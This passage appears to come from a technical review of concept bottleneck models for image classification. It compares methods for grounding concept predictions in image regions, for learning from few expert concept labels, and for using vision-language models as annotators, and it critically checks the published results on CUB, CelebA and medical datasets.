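Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, get the locations from software. They build their vision-language-guided CBM in four steps:

1. A language model lists visual features for each class, which become the candidate concepts.
2. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds things from a text description, searches each training image for the concepts of that image's class. It returns boxes, each with a confidence score.
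3. The program discards boxes below a confidence threshold. A concept counts as present if at least one of its boxes remains. Concepts without a box in any image drop out, which should remove non-visual ideas such as "loud music".
4. The concept predictor trains on whole images and on cut-outs. To make a cut-out, the program crops an image to one randomly chosen box and changes the label to that box's concept.

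Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) explain in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* that the cut-outs encourage concepts to be independent of their background. If a cut-out shows only a bird's tail, the model cannot use the head to infer that the tail is striped, but it can still use that shortcut on whole images. The detector also searches only for concepts listed for the image's class, which preserves some of the co-occurrence between concepts that makes this shortcut possible.

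Srivastava and colleagues' method needs no human concept labels or boxes. As evidence that it learns the right concepts, they show the five bird photographs that most strongly activate each of several concepts. The photographs match the concepts' names, but readers cannot tell from them which pixels the model used.

*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) uses the same detector and then a segmentation model to cut each image into regions. The network encodes each region separately, computes its concept values, and adds up the regions' weighted contributions to the answer. A region's concept values therefore depend only on that region. But every region gets a value for every concept, so "striped tail" could still score highly in a region that shows a wing.

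Eisenberg and colleagues illustrate the locations of concepts with example pictures. Their numerical test on CUB removes or inserts image regions in order of importance and measures how the answer changes. This checks the ranking of regions, but not whether each concept was predicted from the part it names. They also tested their model on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. On the hardest combination of bird and background, it reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 65.1% for the best earlier CBM they tested. This suggests that the model's answers rely less on the background, but it does not measure which part of the image each concept prediction uses.

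### The concept trustworthiness score

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced the 90-pixel window test that Yan and colleagues later adapted. They crop each CUB photograph to the bird, so that all the birds are about the same size. A photograph that has the concept counts as a hit if the window around the map's peak contains the marked position of the part. The concept trustworthiness score is

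(1/C) Σ (hits for concept c / photographs that have concept c),

where C is the number of concepts and the sum runs over all of them. Rare and common concepts count equally.

Standard CBMs scored 19 to 26% with five convolutional networks and 12 to 14% with three vision transformers. The transformer scores are about what a randomly placed window would get in a 224-pixel image, a common input size for these networks.

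Huang and colleagues blame average pooling, which blends the features of all regions before the model predicts any concept. Their CBM replaces it with 2,000 prototypes, learned vectors meant to represent parts of an object. The model compares each prototype with every position in the feature grid and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype. A linear layer computes the concepts from these values. They locate a concept by averaging the similarity maps of its ten most heavily weighted prototypes.

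Three extra losses encourage the maps to line up with the image:

- Cross-layer alignment makes the similarities between positions in the last layer match those in an early layer, which is closer to the pixels.
- Cross-image alignment flips or rotates the image and requires the features to move with it.
- Prediction alignment pulls together the map centres of concepts that describe the same part and pushes apart those of concepts that describe different parts.

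With ResNet-34, one of the networks, the score was 21.1% for a standard CBM, 43.2% with prototypes, and 70.5% with both prototypes and the three losses. Species accuracy did not fall. Training needs a list of which concepts share a part, but no marked part positions. The cropping uses a box around each bird.

The comparison is not entirely even, because Huang and colleagues used prototype maps for their own model and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, for the others. When they blacked out the relevant parts, their model's concept accuracy fell sharply, which is better evidence than the map comparison that the predictions used those parts.

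### Tying each concept to a body part

The part-based CBM in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* ties each of 293 CUB attributes to one of its 12 attention components, so it can predict "wing colour" only from what the wing component attends to. The model's location loss pulls the centre of that component's attention towards the marked position of the wing.

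The localization score is the share of cases in which the most attended patch lies within one patch of the marked position. The image has 32 × 32 patches, so this is a much stricter test than the 90-pixel window.

| Training photographs with marked parts | Attention peak on the right part | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| 27 | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| 54 | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| 539 | 67.0% | 88.8% |
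| 5,394 | 70.4% | 88.9% |

At about 3 seconds per click, one worker could mark 15 locations in each of 27 photographs in 20 minutes. Marking all 5,394 photographs would take 67 hours and raise the score by less than 18 points.

Attending to the right region does not prevent concept leakage. When the study randomly corrupted half of the concepts, the jointly trained model lost hardly any accuracy, while the accuracy of a sequentially trained one nearly collapsed. The joint model's concept values evidently carried extra information about the species, even though its attention was usually on the right part. Still, the attention maps can help diagnose mistakes. If the attention is on the throat and the model predicts the wrong colour, the error is probably in recognising the colour.

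### Lesion outlines in ultrasound

Tonmoy, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, use one lesion outline per image to set the region the model should use for each of 16 concepts. The region is the lesion for concepts about shape, margin and echo pattern, and a band just below it for the shadows and bright areas that a lesion can produce in the tissue beneath. The model computes a map for each concept, and the training loss penalises activity on the map outside that concept's region.

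For the lesion concepts, the map's peak fell inside the zone 91.5% of the time, up from 21.1% for a CBM without this loss. For the band, this rate rose from 9.1% to 66.1%. Diagnosis also seemed to improve slightly, with the area under the ROC curve rising from 0.869 to 0.892, but the difference is smaller than the ordinary CBM's variation between test folds.

The zones are coarse. A map for "margin" counts as a hit anywhere in the lesion, including its centre, so the test cannot show whether the model used the margin.

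Tonmoy and colleagues also trained on deliberately shrunken outlines and tested against the originals. Even with the smallest outlines, the peak for lesion concepts was inside the original lesion 93% of the time. They suggest that moderately tighter outlines act as a useful constraint on training. A simpler explanation is that a shrunken outline lies inside the original, so a model that learns the smaller region will also do well on the larger one. The test provides little evidence about outlines in the wrong place.

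### When the map is right but the prediction is not

Yan and colleagues built EA-CBM, which computes a map for each concept and uses the map's average as the concept's value. Besides the usual losses, it has three that use marked regions:

- Region-filter matching trains the features inside a region to match that region's concept better than any other concept.
- Spatial grounding pushes the map's values up inside the region and down outside it.
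- Matched perturbation blurs out the region and, separately, other areas of the same object. It trains the concept's value to fall more when the right region disappears.

EA-CBM was compared with earlier models on the same CLIP image network, using the 90-pixel window test. Two of those models also aim to improve localization. *SL-CBM* (2026) computes a map for each concept with a small convolution. PGCM matches image segments to prototypes and can use masks to learn the segments.

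| Model | PACO-LVIS | Pascal-Part | MonuMAI | FunnyBirds | CUB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential CBM | 52% | 56% | 65% | 88% | 56% | 86% |
| VLG-CBM | 30% | 57% | 45% | 62% | 22% | 18% |
| SL-CBM | 43% | 43% | 52% | 48% | 24% | 67% |
| Prototype CBM (Huang) | 33% | 36% | 62% | 56% | 28% | 63% |
| PGCM | 46% | 51% | 62% | 60% | 52% | 73% |
| EA-CBM, 5% of masks | 69% | 86% | 78% | 98% | 82% | 100% |
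| EA-CBM, all masks | 83% | 90% | 91% | 99% | 98% | 100% |

Most of the earlier localization methods did worse than an ordinary sequential CBM, partly because of how they were scored. VLG-CBM drops concepts that its detector cannot find, and each dropped concept counts as a miss. The choice of image network also matters. With CLIP's ResNet-50, VLG-CBM had the best score among the earlier models on Pascal-Part (69%) and FunnyBirds (84%). Huang and colleagues had also designed their model for other networks. But the results give no reason to assume that a model with built-in maps or detector boxes will use the right region.

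EA-CBM's high scores are less surprising, because its losses directly train the map that the test examines. Yan and colleagues therefore ran a second test. They painted over the marked region in the image's average colour, did the same to areas of similar size elsewhere on the object, and counted how often removing the right region lowered the concept's value more. A model that ignored the region would manage this about half the time. These are the results for CUB:

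| Region losses used in training | Map peak near the right part | Removing the right part has the larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 66.3% |
| Matching and grounding | 98.2% | 66.6% |
| Perturbation only | 23.5% | 95.2% |
| All three | 98.4% | 96.1% |

Matching and grounding moved almost every map to the right part of the bird but left the predictions no more dependent on that part. Perturbation training made the predictions more dependent on the right part without moving the maps there. A likely explanation is that the network's features at the tail already contain information about the head.

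These results come from single runs, and the removal test resembles the perturbations used in training, although it fills the removed region differently. The two measures agreed better on CelebA's faces, where matching and grounding alone raised the removal result from 76% to 91%. The CUB results still weaken any claim based only on where a map peaks, including the ultrasound scores and the attention scores for bird parts.

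### What the regions cost

Boxes and masks add to the cost of annotation, but a model may need few of them. EA-CBM used 5% of the masks, which covered 200 photographs of birds or 53 of buildings. When Yan and colleagues also restricted the concept labels to the same 53 building photographs, the map still peaked near the right element 68% of the time, but the mean average precision of the concept predictions fell from 81.5% to 47.2%. A model may therefore need more labels to predict concepts accurately than to look at the right region.

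When Yan and colleagues added region losses to the same model with CLIP's vision transformer, task accuracy barely changed. The full method, EA-CBM, did less well with ResNet-50, identifying 54% of CUB's birds compared with 60% for a sequential CBM.

In medicine, an outline of the lesion may already exist, but outlines for individual concepts are rare. Software can supply regions for much less than an expert would charge, but its mistakes then enter the training data. For example, when the part-based bird model learned from part positions found by a clustering program, its attention peaked on the right part only 11 to 21% of the time, partly because some of the "parts" the program found were branches or fences.

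### Can context count as evidence?

All of these methods require someone to decide where the evidence for a concept should be, but some concepts, such as size and overall shape, apply to the whole bird. The part-based model therefore gives 19 such attributes a separate component that can attend to any part of the bird, and Yan and colleagues train whole-bird attributes without regions. Cut-outs could even make size harder to predict, because a crop removes the surroundings that help to show how large something is.

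The evidence for a concept can also lie outside the thing it describes. For example, a breast lesion can have a shadow below it, and a rule that accepted only pixels inside the lesion would penalise a model for correctly using that shadow.

Context can help a model predict even concepts that have a definite location, such as the colour of a hidden tail. Debole and colleagues also note that it is unclear whether leakage should always be avoided, since it has made models more robust to interventions in some settings.

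A concept explanation can mislead its reader about what the model used. Furby and colleagues describe a radiologist who sees the concept "fracture" and assumes that the model used the same features of the X-ray as she did. If it used others, she may overlook something that affected the diagnosis or believe the model used evidence that it didn't. She might also see a fracture in the X-ray herself and trust the model more, although she has checked only its answer and not how it reached it.

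Under this reply, a model can still use context. It could output "tail hidden, probably striped" when it infers the stripes from the species, and "striped tail" only when it detects them. A birdwatcher would then know which statements she can check by looking at the tail.

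## Can a small number of expert labels be enough?

Concept labels form a table with one row per image and one column per concept. Developers who can't afford to fill the whole table can label only some of the images, some of the concepts, or scattered individual entries. Other information, such as the labels of similar images, then has to fill the gaps. The reported losses in accuracy are fairly small for all three options, but many of the tests use CUB, where the task labels are enough to recover almost all the missing concept labels.

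### Labels borrowed from similar images

Hu and colleagues call their semi-supervised model SSCBM. It needs concept labels for only a small share of the training images, while the rest have just a task label. The model is a CEM, which represents each concept by a vector, and images with concept labels train it in the usual way. For every other image, the method produces two substitute labels per concept and compares them:

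1. An image network turns each image into a list of features. The method finds the two labeled images with the most similar features and averages their concept labels, giving the closer one more weight. If the distances are 0.1 and 0.3, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so a concept that only the closer image has gets a neighbour label of 0.75.
2. The network also produces a grid of feature vectors, one for each position in the image. The method computes the cosine similarity between the concept's vector and the feature vector at each position, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The resulting grid is the concept's heatmap.
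3. The method averages the heatmap over all positions to get a single score. If the score is above 0.6, the heatmap label is "present".
4. The alignment loss is the cross-entropy between the neighbour label and the heatmap label.

In symbols, if ĉᵢ is the vector for concept i and V(p, q) is the feature vector at position (p, q) of a P × Q grid, the score is

sᵢ = (1/PQ) Σ ĉᵢ · V(p, q) / (‖ĉᵢ‖ ‖V(p, q)‖), summed over all positions.

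The total loss is L_task + λ₁ L_concept + λ₂ L_align. Hu and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 0.1. If implemented exactly as described, the threshold in step 3 would keep the alignment loss from training anything, because a small change in the score almost never changes the rounded label. The code presumably uses the unrounded score or some approximation.

### Results with a tenth of the labels

Hu and colleagues compared SSCBM, using about 10% of the concept labels, with an ordinary CBM and a CEM that had all of them.

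| Dataset | CBM, all labels: concept, task | CEM, all labels: concept, task | SSCBM, 10%: concept, task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 94.0%, 67.3% | 96.4%, 79.8% | 90.9%, 67.7% |
| AwA2 | 96.5%, 88.7% | 95.9%, 87.0% | 96.5%, 89.8% |
| WBCAtt | 94.2%, 99.7% | 95.3%, 99.7% | 94.0%, 99.7% |
| Seven-point set | 74.3%, 75.4% | 77.2%, 75.9% | 73.7%, 70.1% |

In the abstract, the average shortfall from the best fully supervised model is 2.44 points for concepts and 3.93 for the task. In the detailed results, the average shortfall from the CEM is also 2.44 points for concepts, but 3.79 for the task.

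The gap varies widely across datasets. Task accuracy is 12.2 points below the CEM's on CUB and 5.8 points below on the skin lesions, but 2.8 points above it on AwA2. The blood cells lower the average gap but are not very informative, since every model identifies nearly all of them. Hu and colleagues trained a variant that got only about 60% of the cell concepts right and still classified 99.6% of the cells correctly.

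On CUB, SSCBM matches the ordinary CBM's task accuracy, but the CEM is the better comparison because SSCBM has a CEM's architecture. The fully supervised CEM gets about 4 of 112 concepts wrong per photograph, and SSCBM gets about 10 wrong. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) lists 20% of CUB's concept labels as "present", about twice the share assumed above. At that share, a model that always predicted "absent" would get about 22 concepts wrong per photograph. SSCBM makes a little under half as many errors as that model, and the CEM makes about a fifth as many.

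SSCBM did not beat all the baselines in Hu and colleagues' results, although they write that it did. On AwA2, an ordinary CBM trained on the same neighbour labels had a task accuracy of 91.0%, compared with SSCBM's 89.8%. On CUB, a label-free CBM reached 74.3% without any human concept labels.

The scores also vary for reasons that have little to do with the labels. When Hu and colleagues used a larger image network, ResNet-50, task accuracy on CUB was 74.1% with 10% of the labels, 68.5% with 15% and 75.8% with 20%.

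### One labeled photograph per species

Hu and colleagues use class-level concept labels for CUB and AwA2, and they assume that every training image has a task label. A developer can therefore recover the missing concept labels by copying them between images of the same class, for example from one Savannah sparrow to all the others. One labeled photograph per species is enough to restore the full set of labels without error, and training is then identical to training under full supervision.

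| Training on CUB | Photographs with concept labels | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSCBM, one per species | 200 | 89.0% | 66.7% |
| SSCBM, three per species ("10%") | 600 | 90.9% | 67.7% |
| SSCBM, five per species ("20%") | 1,000 | 92.1% | 70.1% |
| CEM with lookup, one per species | 200 | 96.4% | 79.8% |

The last row is equivalent to the fully supervised CEM because the lookup gives it identical training data. On AwA2, 50 labeled images out of roughly 30,000 would be enough for the lookup.

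SSCBM does worse because its neighbour search doesn't use the species. With one labeled photograph per species, the two nearest labeled photographs always belong to different species, so at least one is from the wrong species. Restricting the search to the same species would make every neighbour label correct.

The CUB and AwA2 results therefore show how much of the information in the concept labels image similarity can recover when the method ignores the species. They don't show how well a model performs without 90% of that information, because it was still available. Measuring that recovery would be useful if the species were also missing for most photographs. Hu and colleagues say their method extends to that case, but they don't test it.

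Labeling three photographs per species takes 67,200 answers, three times as many as filling in the whole lookup table of 200 species and 112 concepts.

### The two datasets where labels can really be missing

The blood cell and skin lesion datasets are a fairer test because they have instance-level labels. On the seven-point skin lesion set, "10%" means nine lesions for each of five diagnoses, or 45 of the 413 training images. If each of the seven criteria takes exactly one value, each image lacks 12 of the 19 yes-or-no concepts, and always predicting "absent" would score 63.2%. SSCBM scored 73.7% and the CEM with all the labels scored 77.2%, so labeling a ninth of the images gave about three quarters of the improvement over always predicting "absent". With 85 labeled lesions, SSCBM reached 76.5%. The loss in diagnostic accuracy with 45 labeled lesions amounts to about 23 fewer correct diagnoses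 on the 395 test images.

SSCBM also did well on the blood cells, with a concept accuracy of 94.0% from 620 labeled cells, compared with 95.3% for the CEM trained on 6,169. However, it reached 91.5% with only five labeled cells, one for each cell type. This suggests that a cell's type largely determines its attributes. If so, copying labels within each type might do nearly as well, but Hu and colleagues do not report that comparison.

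Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model*, argue that the neighbour labels suit clinical images poorly because the features come from a network trained on everyday photographs. Such a network may produce similar features for two ultrasound scans that differ in an important detail. Their model, HyperCBM, links positions with similar features within each scan and blends the linked features before it searches for labelled neighbours. It also learns which concepts tend to occur together. They developed it for ultrasound images of placenta accreta spectrum, a dangerous pregnancy complication, and also tested it on breast ultrasound and SkinCon.

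### How much do the substitute labels contribute?

Hu and colleagues removed each kind of substitute label in turn. Without neighbour labels, the alignment loss compares the heatmap labels with the model's own concept predictions. Without heatmap labels, it compares those predictions with the neighbour labels. These are the results with 10% of the labels:

| Dataset | Full method: concept, task | No neighbour labels | No heatmap labels |
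|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 90.9%, 67.7% | 91.0%, 67.3% | 80.6%, 64.7% |
| WBCAtt | 94.0%, 99.7% | 92.9%, 99.5% | 60.5%, 99.6% |
| Seven-point set | 73.7%, 70.1% | 70.1%, 67.3% | 56.1%, 65.8% |

They conclude that both kinds are necessary. On CUB, the neighbour labels made almost no difference at this level, but they raised task accuracy by 7 points when only one photograph per species had labels. They helped more on the skin lesions.

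The heatmap labels look far more important, but the comparison probably exaggerates their value. Without them, concept accuracy on CUB stayed between 80.6% and 80.9% however many labels the model had, about what it would get by always predicting "absent". On the other two datasets, accuracy fell below that baseline. A very similar model in the study, a CEM trained directly on neighbour labels, scored 84.0% on CUB, 72.3% on the blood cells and 72.2% on the lesions. The variant without heatmap labels learned much less from the same information, so it probably failed to train properly.

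The experiments lack a simpler baseline, a CEM trained on all the task labels and only the available concept labels. Without it, we can't tell how much either kind of substitute label adds.

### Can the alignment loss enforce the right region?

Hu and colleagues present the alignment loss as a remedy for concept predictions that come from irrelevant parts of the image. But the loss uses only the average of the heatmap. The formula for the score can be rewritten as

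sᵢ = uᵢ · v̄,

where uᵢ is the concept vector scaled to length 1 and v̄ is the average of the feature vectors after the same scaling. Shuffling the positions in the grid leaves v̄ unchanged, so the loss is the same whether the high values lie on the tail, the head or the background.

The threshold may even penalise precise heatmaps. Suppose a striped tail fills 5 of 100 grid positions. An ideal heatmap would have a similarity of 1 on the tail and 0 elsewhere, but its average would be only 0.05, so the heatmap label would be "absent". The average would pass the 0.6 threshold only if the other 95 positions averaged about 0.58. When the neighbour label is "present", the loss is therefore lower for a map that is fairly high almost everywhere.

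A map could still peak in the right place, because a concept vector may come to resemble the features of striped tails. But the loss doesn't require the peak to be there, unlike the losses in methods that train on boxes or masks.

The published evidence consists of pictures. Hu and colleagues show maps of three concepts for one Savannah sparrow in the main paper and 13 more sets of examples in the appendix. They do not count how often the maps peak on the right part, and they show no maps from the same model trained without the alignment loss. The pictures are also enlarged versions of the heatmaps used in training. SSCBM predicts a concept from its vector, not from the heatmap, so even a heatmap centred on the tail doesn't show that the prediction depended on the tail. HyperCBM also keeps an alignment loss based on heatmaps.

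### Spreading expert labels with a Gaussian process

Debole and colleagues' model, VH-CBM, also transfers labels between similar images, but it tracks how uncertain each transfer is. It represents each image by an embedding, a list of numbers from a large pretrained network. Debole and colleagues tried CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and DINOv3, which learned from images alone. VH-CBM takes only the embeddings from these networks, and people provide the concept labels.

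For each concept, VH-CBM fits a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value for a new point from nearby points with known values and also estimates the uncertainty. The similarity between images with embeddings z and z′ is

K(z, z′) = α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²),

where ρ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance and α sets the scale. Training starts from ρ = 1.41 and α = 1, which give a similarity of 0.78 at distance 1 and 0.10 at distance 3. In the simplest case, with one labeled image whose score is +1, a starting guess of 0 and no noise, the nearer image gets a predicted score of 0.78 with a variance of 0.40. The farther image gets 0.10 with a variance of 0.99, so the model has learned almost nothing about it. VH-CBM fits α and ρ to the data and makes the possible values of a concept such as colour compete with one another. A linear label predictor then learns from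 the concept scores of all the training images.

The method also uses the uncertainty to choose what to label next. People first label every concept in 40 random images. In each of five further rounds, the method draws 95 random images and selects the most uncertain image-concept pairs for labeling, up to the number of labels needed for 60 full images. For CelebA's faces, with 39 concepts, this is 2,340 of 3,705 pairs per round. The total budget equals 340 fully labeled images.

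The next table gives concept F1, which weights "present" and "absent" equally, so a model that always predicts "absent" scores below 0.5. Derma contains images of skin lesions, and Shapes3d contains images of computer-generated objects.

| Dataset (share labeled) | CBM, all labels | CBM, same budget | CLIP, most uncertain | CLIP, random | DINOv3, most uncertain | DINOv3, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
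| Shapes3d (0.71%) | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| CelebA (1.4%) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Derma (4.8%) | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| CUB (7.0%) | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

VH-CBM, shown in the last four columns, clearly beats an ordinary CBM trained on the same number of labels. On Derma and CUB, it matches or approaches a CBM trained on all the labels. Its probabilities are also much better calibrated. On CUB, its cumulative calibration error was 0.02, compared with 0.32 for the fully supervised CBM.

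Part of this advantage comes from the pretrained embeddings, which the ordinary CBM lacks. A fairer comparison is with a linear classifier that predicts concepts from the same embeddings. With CLIP on CUB, VH-CBM came within about 3 points of this classifier when the classifier was trained on every concept label. With DINOv3 on CelebA and Derma, the linear classifier did as well as VH-CBM with the same small number of concept labels, so the Gaussian process added little there.

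By the final round, asking about the most uncertain concepts instead of random ones had raised the score by only 0.01 to 0.03 with CLIP. With DINOv3, it made no difference on CUB and lowered the score by 0.02 to 0.04 on the other datasets. These averages of three runs suggest that choosing concepts at random is nearly as good.

The CUB budget of 38,080 labels is also larger than the full species table, which has 22,400. Choosing 340 photographs at random would cover only about 164 of the 200 species, while choosing one photograph per species would complete the table with 200. Derma is better evidence for a saving. At the earlier assumptions of one minute per image and $150 an hour, labeling 340 lesions would cost $850, compared with $17,500 for all 7,000 training images. However, Derma's seven "concepts" are diagnoses that determine whether a lesion is malignant.

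Concepts learned from few labels were more entangled than those learned with full supervision. Debole and colleagues measured how far each concept score reflects a single concept, on a scale where 1 is best. On CelebA, VH-CBM scored 0.40 to 0.43, while the fully supervised CBM scored 0.75. They did not test which part of the image the concept predictions relied on, and using an embedding of the whole image does not restrict the predictions to any particular part.

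### Labels missing at random

The simplest way to handle a missing concept label is to leave it out of the loss. Park did this for LC-CBM and several other models, after deleting 30 to 70% of the training labels at random. These are the task accuracies on CUB:

| Labels missing | Soft CBM | Hard CBM | Stochastic CBM | LC-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 67.3% | 69.9% | 72.4% |
| 30% | 67.4% | 67.6% | 69.7% | 70.9% |
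| 50% | 66.6% | 66.7% | 69.1% | 70.8% |
| 70% | 65.3% | 65.5% | 67.3% | 65.6% |

The soft CBM lost only about 2 points when 70% of the labels were missing. LC-CBM lost nearly 7, mostly as the share of missing labels rose from 50% to 70%, perhaps because it has to learn typical combinations of concepts from incomplete lists.

Lookup also explains much of this robustness. With 24 training photographs per species, the chance that all 24 lack the label for a particular concept is 0.7²⁴, or about 1 in 5,000, so only about four of the 22,400 entries in the species table would have no label.

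CIFAR-10 does not have this problem because its concept labels differ from image to image, although software produced them. With 70% of the labels missing, task accuracy fell from 69.6% to 67.3% for the soft CBM and from 71.5% to 70.9% for LC-CBM.

Park also compared scattering the labels across all the images with concentrating them in fewer images, this time using a fixed CLIP network. On CIFAR-100, which has 892 concepts, a hard CBM reached 62.0% accuracy with all the labels, 60.3% with a random 10% of them, and 53.7% when the same number of labels covered every concept in 10% of the images. Scattering gives the model ten times as many labeled images. For LC-CBM, the two layouts gave about the same accuracy, 60.9% and 61.2%. Scattering may still take more of a specialist's time than the gain in accuracy justifies, because a specialist can judge several concepts in one look at an image.

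Having few concept labels, like having wrong ones, can make concept predictions worse without lowering task accuracy. On CIFAR-10, LC-CBM's task accuracy was 87.7% with all the concept labels and 87.9% with 3% of them, but the area under the ROC curve for its predictions of concepts that nobody had corrected fell from 0.961 to 0.933.

### Labeling fewer concepts

In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a concept embedding model (CEM) with labels for only 28 of CUB's 112 concepts, chosen at random. They then fitted a linear classifier to predict the other 84 concepts from the CEM's vectors, and it was right 94.3% of the time. The same test on a hybrid CBM, which adds unlabeled units to the labeled concepts, gave 91.8%.

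They take this as a sign that CEM vectors are more interpretable, but leakage would produce the same result. On CUB, vectors that reveal the species also reveal the other 84 concepts, so the vector for "white wings" could help predict leg colour without containing anything about legs. The experiment also doesn't show that fewer labels are needed, because the linear classifier needed labels for the 84 concepts to learn them.

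### Is a missing label better than a wrong one?

Developers with a fixed budget can buy a few careful labels or many careless ones. Information theory gives a rough exchange rate. If a concept is present half the time, a correct label carries one bit of information. A label that is missing with probability m carries 1 − m bits on average, and a label that is wrong with probability γ carries 1 − H(γ), where

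H(γ) = −γ log₂ γ − (1 − γ) log₂(1 − γ).

| Labels wrong | Share of missing labels that loses as much information |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 20% | 72% |
| 30% | 88% |
| 40% | 97% |

Wrong labels do more damage than missing ones because nothing marks them as wrong during training. Deleting 30% of CUB's labels lowered the task accuracy of Park's soft CBM by 0.1 points. When Park and colleagues, a separate group, trained a CBM jointly, it was 15 points less accurate with 30% of the labels flipped than with 10% flipped. The two studies used different networks, so only the direction of the difference is reliable. Fenoglio and colleagues found within one study that corrupting 90% of the labels did more damage than hiding 90%.

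Developers should therefore not turn blanks into "absent", as the usual conversion of CheXpert's labels does.

Careless labels can still be better value if they are cheap enough. At the wages assumed earlier, one specialist's label costs as much as ten from crowd workers. If the specialist is always right and the workers' errors are independent, the ten labels carry more information than the specialist's one as long as fewer than about 32% of them are wrong. Developers would have to combine the workers' answers to benefit, for example by a vote, and combining them doesn't help if all the untrained workers mistake a faint shadow for a bone spur.

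## Can vision-language models replace expert annotators?

For a fraction of a cent, a vision-language model (VLM) can judge whether an image shows a concept, so price is no longer much of an obstacle to labeling every concept in every image. The quality of the labels is harder to establish, because most tests compare them with flawed reference labels and many used models that are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

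### Similarity scores and direct answers

CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and both produce embeddings of the same length. The cosine similarity between the embeddings of a photograph and the phrase "striped tail" can therefore serve as a score for that concept. A label-free CBM trains its concept predictor to reproduce these scores. Language in a Bottle (LaBo) instead passes the scores directly to the label predictor, so it has to run CLIP every time it classifies an image.

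In the more direct method, a developer asks the model whether a training image contains the concept and records a yes or a no. LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images, outputs text, while Grounding DINO, the detector in VLG-CBM, outputs boxes. Developers can also use the boxes to train a CBM to rely on the right part of the image.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole and colleagues compared both kinds of label with the labels that come with three datasets. They used each dataset's own list of concepts, not one generated by a language model. The lists contain 112 concepts for CUB's birds, 39 for CelebA's faces and 42 for the computer-generated objects in Shapes3d. Precision is how often a label is right when the model gives it, and recall is how often the model gives the label when it should.

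| Model | Shapes3d: precision, recall | CelebA: precision, recall | CUB: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

CLIP produces scores, not yes-or-no labels, so Debole and colleagues used reference labels from part of the test set to fit a conversion for each concept, which gave CLIP some help.

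All three models did badly on Shapes3d, even though its concepts are as simple as "red wall" and "sphere shaped object". Its labels are exact because a program drew the pictures. Two of the models did extremely well on the plumage of 200 bird species, which most people would find much harder. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial images in Shapes3d are too unlike the photographs the models learned from.

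### Why the agreement on birds is suspiciously high

For CUB, the reference labels that Debole and colleagues call a gold standard are class-level majority votes. The crowd workers' own answers match these votes only about 82% of the time.

The published figures imply a much closer match for the detector. The examples here assume that "present" and "absent" count equally in the averages, and that 20% of CUB's labels are "present". A model that found 80% of the present concepts and never reported an absent one would score 0.98 for precision and 0.90 for recall, almost exactly Grounding DINO's result. It would agree with 96% of the labels. A model that found only 32% of the present concepts, also with no false reports, would score 0.93 for precision and 0.66 for recall, almost exactly LLaVA's result.

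Both models probably had information about the species, since it is hard to believe that either could look at 112 fine details of a bird and almost never report one that the table lists as absent. In VLG-CBM, the detector searches an image only for the concepts listed for the image's class. If Debole and colleagues kept that restriction in their 2025 preprint and took the lists from CUB's class-level table, the detector could not have reported a concept that the table lists as absent. They do not say whether they did. The prompt they print for LLaVA gives the image's class before asking about the concept.

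De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, show how much such a restriction can matter. They replaced the concepts in VLG-CBM with random phrases such as "bird pizza" and changed nothing else. The model still classified CUB's birds about as well as an ordinary network, using only one or two "concepts" per prediction. If the detector searches for "bird pizza" only in photographs of one species, every positive label in effect identifies that species.

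When De Santis and colleagues had the detector search every photograph for every concept, accuracy dropped substantially with random phrases and also dropped with real concepts. The labels were also hard to learn. A CBM trained on them reached a concept AUC of only 0.62 on CUB, where 0.5 is chance. Grounding DINO's high score on birds is therefore weak evidence that it detects the features it labels.

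### Accurate answers from poor concepts

Debole and colleagues then trained CBMs on the machine-made labels. The task on CelebA was to predict the recorded gender of a celebrity from the other 39 attributes. They also trained a standard CBM on the dataset's human labels. Besides task performance and concept AUC, they measured three properties of the predicted concepts:

- Leakage is the average advantage that a classifier gets from predicted concepts over true ones, measured on growing sets of concepts that start with those least related to the answer.
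- Disentanglement is 1 if each predicted concept carries information about only one true concept, and 0 if it carries equal information about all of them.
- Impurity measures how far the relationships between predicted and true concepts differ from the relationships among the true concepts themselves, with 0 meaning no difference.

| Model on CelebA | Source of concept labels | Task F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement | Impurity |
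|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | People | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| CBM trained on LLaVA's answers | LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| LaBo | CLIP | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Label-free CBM | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

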